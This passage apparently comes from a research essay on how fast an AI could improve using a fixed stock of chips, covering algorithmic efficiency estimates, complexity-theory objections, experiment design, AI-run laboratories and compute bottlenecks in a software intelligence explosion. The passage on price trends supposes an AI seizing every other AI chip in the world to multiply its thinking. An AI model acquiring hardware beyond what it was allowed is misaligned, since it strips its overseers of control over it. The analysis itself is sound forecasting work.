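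Nearly all the progress came from doing fewer operations. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that engineering contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026, because the starting program was already well tuned. The contest results suggest that models of this size have needed about 1.6 times less compute each year since GPT-2's release in 2019, or about 2.2 times less with better training data included. The gains look only slightly smaller on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks to fail on bigger models.

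Karpathy made the same comparison in dollars in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), reporting that he matched GPT-2 for about $73, 600 times less than it cost seven years earlier. The cost fell 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. If hardware became about eleven times cheaper per operation, as Gundlach estimates for 2019 to 2024, software accounts for a fall of roughly 1.8-fold a year.

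AI agents now set some of these records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents cut training steps on a related track from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%, in about 10,000 runs. Whether AI could speed up algorithmic progress in general depends partly on how much compute its experiments need, which a later section covers.

### Why price is not efficiency

Most figures for recent progress in running large models are prices, because companies publish what they charge but rarely how many operations their models perform. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, with Luke Emberson), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative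 technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports that it fell six times as fast as the price of computing power. If that comparison uses a logarithmic scale, the price of computing power fell about 1.5-fold a year.

The price of a given level of performance can fall much faster than average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, highlights an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, roughly 725 times less. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 45-fold in that time.

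Prices can also fall without any saving in compute. Hardware gets cheaper, and sellers accept thinner margins when competitors arrive. A small new model may match an older one on a particular test because its developers trained it for that kind of question, yet be worse at other tasks. The price of an answer also may not reflect the full cost of training, which may have included running a much larger model to write training examples.

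Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. Using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. This is well below an older estimate from Epoch AI, which found that the price per token fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Newer models often write many more tokens per answer, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

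To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about a factor of 3 per year, which they attribute to algorithms. Tadepalli gives this estimate as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

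This remainder still includes better training data, small models trained on the outputs of large ones, and any engineering that serves more users per chip. All of these would help an AI with a fixed stock of chips, but the ceilings described above would limit the engineering gains.

If an AI kept up a threefold annual gain, it would get nine times as much from the same chips after two years. At the end of 2025, a system with OpenAI's chips could have gained about as much by taking over every other AI chip in the world. The two gains would multiply, so a system that achieved both could do roughly 60 to 90 times as much thinking.

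But the best models have become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the leading model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant cost improved about half as fast as the leading scores. Someone with a fixed stock of chips would have seen the slower rate of improvement, unless they ran fewer copies of the model.

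Training has become more efficient too. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months (confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the threefold estimate from prices and a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The numbers are surprisingly close, given that Epoch's covers training and the price-based estimate covers the cost of running models.

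The agreement also disappears when researchers use other methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A developer who is catching up has advantages that the leader lacked, such as published methods and text written by stronger models. A superintelligence would have no stronger model to learn from, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast it could get smarter. But it could write the training text for smaller versions of itself, so these high estimates may be a better guide to how little compute it would need to run copies at nearly its own level.

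Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of this kind nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data, and less from new algorithms.

| Source | What improved | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Price of a given test score | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given test score | 5 to 10 |
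| *The Price of Progress* | The part of that fall due to algorithms | About 3 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Training compute to match an existing model | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given accuracy | 2.8 |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Training compute for a model the size of GPT-2 | 1.6 |

### Progress that appears only at large scale

The low figure for small models may reflect a general pattern. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but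 all the innovations together cut compute by only a factor of 7.9, because some of the savings overlapped.

The rest of the gain seems to come from innovations that save more as training runs get bigger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. To see how a saving can grow with scale, let the loss be a model's error in predicting text, above the minimum that no model can beat. Suppose it falls with training compute *C* in proportion to *C*^(−α) for the old design and *C*^(−β) for the new one. The new design can then match the old one with less compute, and the factor it saves grows in proportion to

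*C*^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If α is 70% of β, every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 8.

In the experiments, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at a high level of loss and 29 at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplies that by 3.7, and the innovations that help equally at every scale multiply it by another 2.6. Together, these changes make training about 3,400 times more efficient at that scale, but they might make it only 20 times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP.

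Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example in which developers train bigger models every year but keep using the same modern design. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM of the same scale, but it doesn't rise at all against an ordinary transformer, because the design is always twice as efficient as the transformer.

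This is a serious problem for extrapolating past efficiency gains to a fixed stock of chips. If training runs stopped growing, the gains that depend on their growth would stop too. Only the factor of 2.6 would be left, or about 9% a year over eleven years. Tadepalli, working from an earlier version of the same results, also gets about 9% and notes that it is far below other measures. In their own model, Tadepalli gives the 9% estimate a weight of one sixth and the estimate from prices a weight of one half.

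The same finding also supports the opposite case. In 2023, a lab that knew only about LSTMs and had enough chips for a training run of 10^22 FLOP could have become several hundred times more efficient on the same chips by learning about transformers. An AI with today's chips would start at a much larger scale, since the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Nobody knows whether there is another design that improves on the transformer as the transformer improved on the LSTM, but if there is, the AI could get the whole gain as soon as it found that design. Software progress on fixed hardware might then come in rare, large jumps with little progress in between.

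A design whose advantage grows with scale would be valuable, but the same property could make it hard to find. It may be hundreds of times better than the design it replaces at full scale, yet look ordinary or even worse in a small test. The AI might have to use a large share of its chips to find out, unless it could predict the result from theory.

The number 352 is uncertain because it is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters, so a small error in either exponent would change it a lot. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything else developers have introduced since 2023, including reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But reasoning models need more compute for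 each answer, so a fixed stock of chips could run fewer copies, which would offset some of that gain.

### The objection from computational complexity

Some sceptics argue that no realistic improvement in software or hardware would help much, because the problems that matter get harder too quickly as they get larger. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2^*n* steps, an AI with ten times the computing power can handle only about three more parts in the same time, and one with a thousand times the power can handle about ten more.

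*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes a version of this argument from the writer Ramez Naam. Naam says that if the effort of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure apparently comes from the square root of 2, which is about 70% of 2.

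The arithmetic is inconsistent. By the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could only have designed an AI of intelligence 1, but it has already designed one of intelligence 2. Under a rule adjusted to fit that fact, the AI designs a successor of intelligence 2.83, which designs one of 3.36, and the series levels off at 4, twice the first AI's intelligence, instead of going backwards. Naam's broader conclusion still holds, because there is no runaway growth if each generation gets the same time and hardware.

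Gwern's main reply is that complexity results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while practical work rarely requires either. The travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Chess is also very hard to solve exactly, but programs play it better than any human without solving it.

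Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, which are differences in speed that do not depend on the size of the problem. The entire 60,000-fold gain in Leiserson's example is a constant factor. Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large consequences, just as a slightly better chess player wins most games.

Gwern objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, when a capable AI could simply get more. This objection is weaker if the AI is limited to the chips that already exist. An AI that starts at a leading lab could then get perhaps ten times more computing power, which on a problem that takes 2^*n* steps is only enough to handle about three more parts. Some problems seem to be this hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and modern encryption depends on that. For these problems, the sceptics are right that more hardware barely helps, unless somebody finds a better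 algorithm.

In October 2026 AI found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, where many theorists had expected none. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs, in the worst case, a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI released a refutation with a computer-checked proof on October 26. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

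The refutation is good evidence that a better researcher may be able to get past limits that experts believe in but haven't proved. Gwern had listed this possibility as one way around complexity results, but ranked it the least important in practice.

It also has almost no bearing on how fast a computer can solve an actual 3-SAT problem. An algorithm that took 2^(100*n*/log₂ *n*) steps, a running time invented for illustration, would refute the hypothesis because its exponent grows more slowly than *n*. But it would beat trying every combination only on formulas with more than 10^30 variables. Programs that are exponentially slow in the worst case already solve planning problems with millions of variables, because those problems have structure that the programs can use. And the class of problems that includes 3-SAT may still have no fast general method, since whether P equals NP remains open.

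Matrix multiplication shows the same gap between theory and practice. The standard method for multiplying two tables with *n* rows and columns takes about *n*³ steps, and theorists have known for decades of methods whose step count grows more slowly than *n*^2.4. The libraries that AI developers use don't include these methods, because the methods' constant factors are so large that they would be slower than the standard method on any table a computer could hold.

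## Can faster thinking make experiments sharper?

Better software lets the same chips do more thinking, but a lot of research consists of waiting for results. The last of the four levers is choosing better experiments, so that an AI needs fewer of them or learns more from each. This section deals mostly with laboratory experiments. Experiments that use up AI chips raise a separate problem, covered in the next section.

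Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that faster thinking can make experiments sharper in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page in their book's online supplement. They first concede that speeding up one part of a task doesn't shorten the rest. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel could not get the trip below the one hour spent in the shop.

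In research, thinking is the travel and waiting for experiments is the hour in the shop. If a project needs *T* weeks of thinking at human speed, an AI thinks *s* times faster, and *n* experiments have to follow one another at *t* weeks each, then

total time = *T*/*s* + *n* × *t*

A project with 20 weeks of thinking and ten two-week experiments would take people 40 weeks. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over 20 weeks, but only about six if three experiments were enough.

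### Replacing tests with thought

Yudkowsky and Soares think the limit is weaker than the shopping example suggests, because an AI can spend thought to save tests. They describe six ways to do it:

- It can reread old data, since earlier observations may already contain the answer.
- It can look for a faster test that is just as reliable.
- It can run many quick but unreliable tests at once. If each of fifteen tests is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time.
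- It can run one complicated experiment that bears on several questions, then untangle the results. This pays off when thinking is cheaper than another test.
- It can build quicker instruments. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all.
- It can design for several outcomes, by taking its ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever is right.

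In a classic example of rereading old data, Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts that no publication had connected the two findings. Swanson found a new hypothesis without running an experiment, and an AI that had read every paper might find thousands. But doctors still had to give patients fish oil to learn whether it helped.

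Some of the other methods have limits that are easy to miss. The majority vote works only if the tests go wrong independently. If fifteen cell cultures are fed from the same contaminated bottle, all fifteen results will be wrong. Designing for several outcomes quickly takes more work as uncertainties are added, because ten uncertainties with two possible answers each make 1,024 combinations.

### Relativity, space probes and the human genome

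Yudkowsky and Soares support the argument with three main cases from history. The first is general relativity, which Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919. Einstein had finished the theory in November 1915, three and a half years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait at eight years, which would instead fit an earlier calculation from 1911, and say that it held up no real progress.

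Yudkowsky and Soares's main point still holds after the correction. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure. Scientists tend to discount such successes because a theory can easily be tailored to known results. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a more careful reasoner could count them as evidence without this discount. Thinking was also the slow part of the work. Einstein worked on the problem from 1907 to 1915, and a mind a thousand times faster might have needed three days.

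But the case also shows how old data can mislead. Urbain Le Verrier, who found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, had earlier explained an oddity in Uranus's orbit by predicting a new planet, and astronomers found Neptune where he said it would be. He therefore proposed another unseen planet near Mercury, which was a sensible inference from the same kind of data, but wrong. Einstein's own 1911 calculation of the bending of starlight gave only half the correct value. General relativity is also one of the greatest successes of pure thought in science, so it's a poor guide to how often pure thought succeeds.

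The second case is the contrast between software and space probes. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they try things and fix whatever breaks. Nobody can repair a probe near Saturn, so its engineers think much harder before launch, pack in many instruments and make them controllable from Earth. This is good evidence that people plan more when tests are harder to run. The planning works partly because physicists understand motion through empty space extremely well, and because engineers can test most parts on the ground. Even so, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones.

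The third case is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the sequencing happened quickly, near the end, with better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as an example of clever people finding and removing a bottleneck.

The project took only 13% less time than planned, and the planners had already counted on some improvement in technology. But a team that had the final equipment from the start could have finished in a fraction of the thirteen years. The project is therefore strong evidence that faster instruments are valuable, but somebody had to invent, build and install them. An AI in a data centre would need other people's factories and laboratories to do that.

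### How much one experiment can tell

Information theory limits what even a perfect reasoner can learn from a test. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An experiment with *k* equally likely outcomes yields at most

log₂ *k* bits

An experiment yields less information on average if one outcome is much more likely than the others. A yes-or-no test whose result is 99% certain in advance yields only 0.08 bits on average.

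A well-known puzzle shows the limit at work. One of twelve coins is fake and is either heavier or lighter than the rest. The task is to find it, and to say which, using only a balance. There are 12 × 2 = 24 possibilities. A weighing has three outcomes (left side heavier, right side heavier, or level), so two weighings have 3 × 3 = 9 combined outcomes and cannot tell 24 possibilities apart. Three weighings have 27, which is just enough if each weighing splits the possibilities almost evenly:

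1. Weigh coins 1 to 4 against coins 5 to 8. Each outcome leaves 8 possibilities.
2. If the sides balance, weigh coins 9, 10 and 11 against coins 1, 2 and 3, which must be good. If coins 1 to 4 were heavier, weigh 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6. (If they were lighter, do the same with the two groups swapped.) At most 3 possibilities remain.
3. One more weighing settles it. If coins 1, 2 and 5 were heavier in the second step, for example, then coin 1 or 2 is heavy or coin 6 is light. Weigh 1 against 2. The heavier one is the fake, and if they balance, it is coin 6.

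Someone who compared the coins in pairs might need seven weighings. Good design cuts that to three, but no intelligence could cut it to two with the same balance.

The number of tests is often less important than the number of rounds, because tests in the same round can run side by side. Suppose an engineer wants to know the load at which a material breaks, to one part in 1,000 of the possible range. Each test applies one load to a fresh sample and shows whether it breaks. Since log₂ 1,000 is just under 10, ten tests are enough if each one halves the remaining range. But then each test has to wait for the last. The alternative is to run more tests at once:

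| Rounds | Tests in each round | Tests in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With two rounds, the first 31 tests divide the range into 32 parts, and the next 31 divide the correct part into 32 again, which is enough because 32 × 32 = 1,024. If each round takes a week, the engineer finishes eight weeks sooner than with ten tests in sequence, but runs 52 more tests. A theory that narrowed the range tenfold in advance would cut the ten sequential tests to seven and the 999 simultaneous tests to 99.

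Some problems can be solved in one round with very few tests. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. A laboratory can number the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare one pool for each digit. It adds a drop of each sample to every pool where that sample's number has a 1. It then tests all ten pools at once, and the positive pools mark the 1s in the infected sample's number. This is the fourth method on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, because each pool mixes hundreds of samples and the laboratory must decode the results together to identify the infected one.

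An instrument that can distinguish more outcomes also raises the limit on how much a measurement can reveal. A gauge with 1,000 distinguishable readings can yield nearly 10 bits per measurement, compared with at most one for a yes-or-no test. A good photograph can yield far more, although most of those bits may be irrelevant to the question.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian experimental design is the standard method for finding the most informative test. A researcher lists the possible hypotheses, gives each a probability *p*, and measures the total uncertainty as

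*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The expected information gain of an experiment is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after seeing the result. For the first weighing in the coin puzzle, the expected gain is 1.58 bits with four coins on each side, 1.5 bits with three, and 1 bit with six, because with six the sides can never balance.

Researchers care about more than information. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for automated laboratories that scores each possible experiment by the expected usefulness of its result plus the expected information gain, minus penalties for cost and risk. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score, updates its probabilities and recalculates the scores. Adam, an early robot scientist that King helped build, worked similarly. It studied yeast genes, chose experiments that would distinguish between its competing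 hypotheses, and revised their probabilities after each result.

Choosing experiments well takes a lot of computation. With a million hypotheses and 1,000 possible experiments, a program has to predict a billion results to find the best next step. If it plans three steps ahead, there are a billion possible sequences and 10^15 predictions. If each prediction is a small simulation that takes 10^12 FLOP, the plan takes 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs have probably passed. Good approximations greatly reduce this total, but it is a clear case where more compute or better algorithms would make experiments sharper.

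Choosing experiments well also requires a good model of what might be true. Suppose that samples 1 and 2 in the blood test are both infected. Their numbers in binary are 01 and 10, so the positive pools give 11, which is 3, and the laboratory wrongly reports that the healthy patient who gave sample 3 is infected. An infection in sample 3 alone would have produced the same results, so thinking about them for longer couldn't reveal the mistake. The laboratory needs either a reason to suspect two infections or another test. A more intelligent designer would be more likely to anticipate this and include a check, but the check would add back some of the testing that pooling saved.

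### What thinking cannot replace

*Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, takes its title from Kevin Kelly's term for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly, cited earlier for the view that slow processes would soon limit fast minds, argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Kelly also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, but not instantly, because cells metabolise at their own pace and even simulations have to be checked against the real thing.

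Kelly's argument is well supported when two hypotheses predict the same results in every experiment so far. More thought can then help choose between them only by showing that one is simpler or by finding a new way to test them. The claim that existing papers are far from enough is harder to assess, because Swanson's discovery shows that the literature contains answers nobody has noticed, and nobody knows how many more there are.

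Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes a middle position. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, compares intelligence to pilots in an air force: more pilots do not help much when there are too few planes. The essay lists five things that limit how much additional intelligence is worth:

- The outside world has its own speed. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies in people often take years.
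- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, customs and people's willingness to cooperate slow things down, as with the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

If each breaking test in the earlier example gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, it would yield only 0.53 bits, and the engineer would need about 19 tests instead of 10. If it were wrong 40% of the time, it would yield 0.03 bits, and the engineer would need about 340 tests. In a chaotic system, small errors keep doubling. If they double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, and thinking harder about the old measurements adds almost nothing.

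Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time, because intelligence can find ways around them. For example, an AI might develop a test on cells that replaces one on animals. Amodei estimates that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. Amodei's evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that some could have come much earlier. The main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes. Amodei says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used this way.

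The history of CRISPR supports this only in part. In 1987 biologists noticed a repeating pattern in bacterial DNA but did not know what it did. In 2005 several groups compared it with virus sequences already in databases and guessed that it was a defence against viruses. Laboratory work confirmed the guess in 2007, and researchers turned the system into an editing tool in 2012. A faster thinker could have made the guess sooner, but only once the databases held enough virus sequences, and the steps before and after it required experiments.

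### Laboratories where AI chose the experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. Most use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next test where the model predicts a good result or its prediction is very uncertain. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments such programs save. The median saving was a factor of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100, and savings tended to be larger when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust.

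Most of these comparisons were with random choice, which is easy to beat. Someone who picks designs at random has an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% after 69 tries, so a factor of 6 would cut that to about 12 tries. In many cases the researchers also replayed old results instead of running new experiments.

The few comparisons with people show smaller or slower gains. In one, the program and 50 expert chemists each tried to improve the yield of the same reaction, using results from a database. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the program's average was ahead, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists presumably knew more at the start and the program made better use of the results, and a superintelligence should have both advantages.

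Language models bring some of that prior knowledge, and they can write their own analysis programs. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue dyes with water so that the mixture absorbed light the same way as a target. Claude did not know that the task involved colour. It matched the three targets in 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 for the first two and did not match the third within 48.

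The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each method had one attempt per target and Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures. Claude had matched two of the targets before Bayesian optimisation had started choosing its own mixtures. Still, the experiment separates faster thinking from better thinking unusually well. Claude took an average of 19 seconds to choose a mixture, and the robot then needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. Choosing instantly would therefore have saved 7% of the time, while better choices cut the number of mixtures needed for the first target by 52%.

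A superintelligence could not have saved many more measurements on this task. If absorption had simply added up, four measurements (one of each liquid) would have been enough to calculate the right mixture, and a fifth could have confirmed it. A perfect experimenter might therefore have been two to five times as efficient as Claude. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the absorption did not quite add up and the measurements were noisy.

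The largest experiment of this kind relied more on scale than on careful choice. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and the laboratory tested over 36,000 of them in six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 per gram.

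It's hard to tell how much of the 40% came from GPT-5's choices, because the laboratory didn't test another method of choosing mixtures under the same conditions. After the third of six rounds, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every mixture. GPT-5 also received internet access, analysis tools and the paper with the previous best recipe. Performance jumped in the next round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the results cover one protein and one production system. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a podcast page featuring Ginkgo's chief executive, credits round-the-clock experiments and shared data rather than greater intelligence.

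Waiting for reactions took up little of the project's six months. The reactions usually took 20 hours, so six rounds in sequence required only about five days. Most of the time went on other things, such as preparing materials and sharing robots. A larger or better organised laboratory could have gone much faster with the same chemistry. Because each test was inexpensive, mistakes also cost little. GPT-5 once made a units error of the kind that doomed the Mars orbiter, and it spoiled one plate out of 480.

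The project also provides evidence that experiments are hard to judge in advance. In the first three rounds, a second language model playing a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores.

Smaller projects have had mixed results. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that raised the yield of a chemical process from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. The agent's second task was to make a liquid meet a surface at an angle within one degree of 65 degrees. It reduced the angle from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees, then correctly concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target. Stopping in such cases also saves experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden have rebuilt Eve, Adam's successor, around language models. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter*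 (2026), Eve now proposes and evaluates its own yeast experiments.

On broader tests, current AI is unreliable at choosing experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gave ten AI agents six tasks based on published data from biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent could obtain between 2% and 11% of the possible measurements, in three or four rounds. To pass, it had to find enough good designs and predict which untested ones would do well. The agents passed 51 of 180 trials, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 72% of its trials. But by the second round, even the runs that eventually failed picked good designs 2 to 7.6 times as often as random choice would.

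*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genetics laboratories and asked AI agents what to do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. These were based on what each laboratory had decided, so an agent with a better idea could lose marks. The agents interpreted earlier results well but were weaker at working out which fact mattered. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. More time did not obviously help. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the same, although Claude typically took 35 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra took five.

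A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work than with desk work, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

A laboratory test shows whether a result occurred but doesn't test the AI's explanation of it, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out. GPT-5 suggested several reasons why its mixtures worked, which Smith and colleagues found plausible but in need of further experiments. An AI can replace future tests with reasoning only if its explanations are right, so it will have to use some of its experiments to check them.

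### When a simulation or a proof is enough

A good simulation can replace many physical tests. In one study from Adesiji and colleagues' review, researchers looked for plastic structures that absorb a lot of energy when crushed. A program that started with computer simulations needed a tenth as many physical experiments as one that started without them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Simulation works best where scientists already know the underlying rules, as they do for solid objects under load.

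Protein structure shows how far computation can replace experiments when the rules are too complicated to calculate directly. Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours and then designs molecular machines. Since then, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has learned to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and King reports that its database covers more than 200 million proteins. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months. But AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured over several decades, so it replaced new experiments by drawing on many old ones. A simulation trained this way is also least reliable for cases unlike those in its data, which are often the ones researchers most want to understand.

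In mathematics, a proof settles the question without a physical test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate answer almost for free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI has improved on results that had stood for decades by generating huge numbers of candidates and checking them all, and the proofs about 3-SAT in October 2026 needed no laboratory either. In fields like these, the waiting time *t* is close to zero, so faster thinking translates almost directly into faster progress. Simulations and checks still have to run on chips, though, so an AI that uses them to avoid the laboratory saves weeks of waiting but needs more computing power.

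## Would AI research run short of compute for experiments?

AI researchers test a new algorithm by training or running a model, so their experiments need chips rather than a laboratory. AIs run on the same kind of chips. If AIs take over the research and the stock of chips is fixed, their thinking and their experiments have to share those chips, and more thinking doesn't by itself produce more experiments.

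### The loop and the brake

Suppose a company has an AI that can do everything its human researchers do, and enough chips to run a million copies of it. The software feedback loop then works like this:

1. The copies look for better algorithms, and find one that halves the compute each copy needs.
2. The same chips can now run two million copies, or a million copies of a more capable model.
3. The larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

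If each round takes less time than the last, AI progress accelerates without new hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Good ideas usually get harder to find, so the workforce has to grow fast enough to make up for it.

The need to run experiments slows research. Two million copies may have twice as many ideas as one million, but the company has no more chips to test them on. It can move chips from running copies to running experiments, but then it has fewer copies doing research.

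Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into an equation. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *K* the compute for experiments and *L* the amount of thinking. Then

rate of improvement in *A* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

*F* is the research effort that compute and thinking produce together, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is below 1 if each percentage improvement is harder to find than the one before.

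The loop comes in through *L*. If *H* is the number of human researchers, *I* the compute for running AI researchers, and *c* the compute that one copy needed at the start, then

*L* = *H* + *A* × *I*/*c*

Better algorithms raise *L* on the same chips, while *K* stays where it was.

### How far thinking can replace compute

The result depends on how well *F* can grow when only *L* does. Economists usually describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

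*F*(*K*, *L*) = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace compute. At σ = 0, research needs the two in a fixed proportion, so extra thinking is useless without more compute, and vice versa. When σ is above 1, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other.

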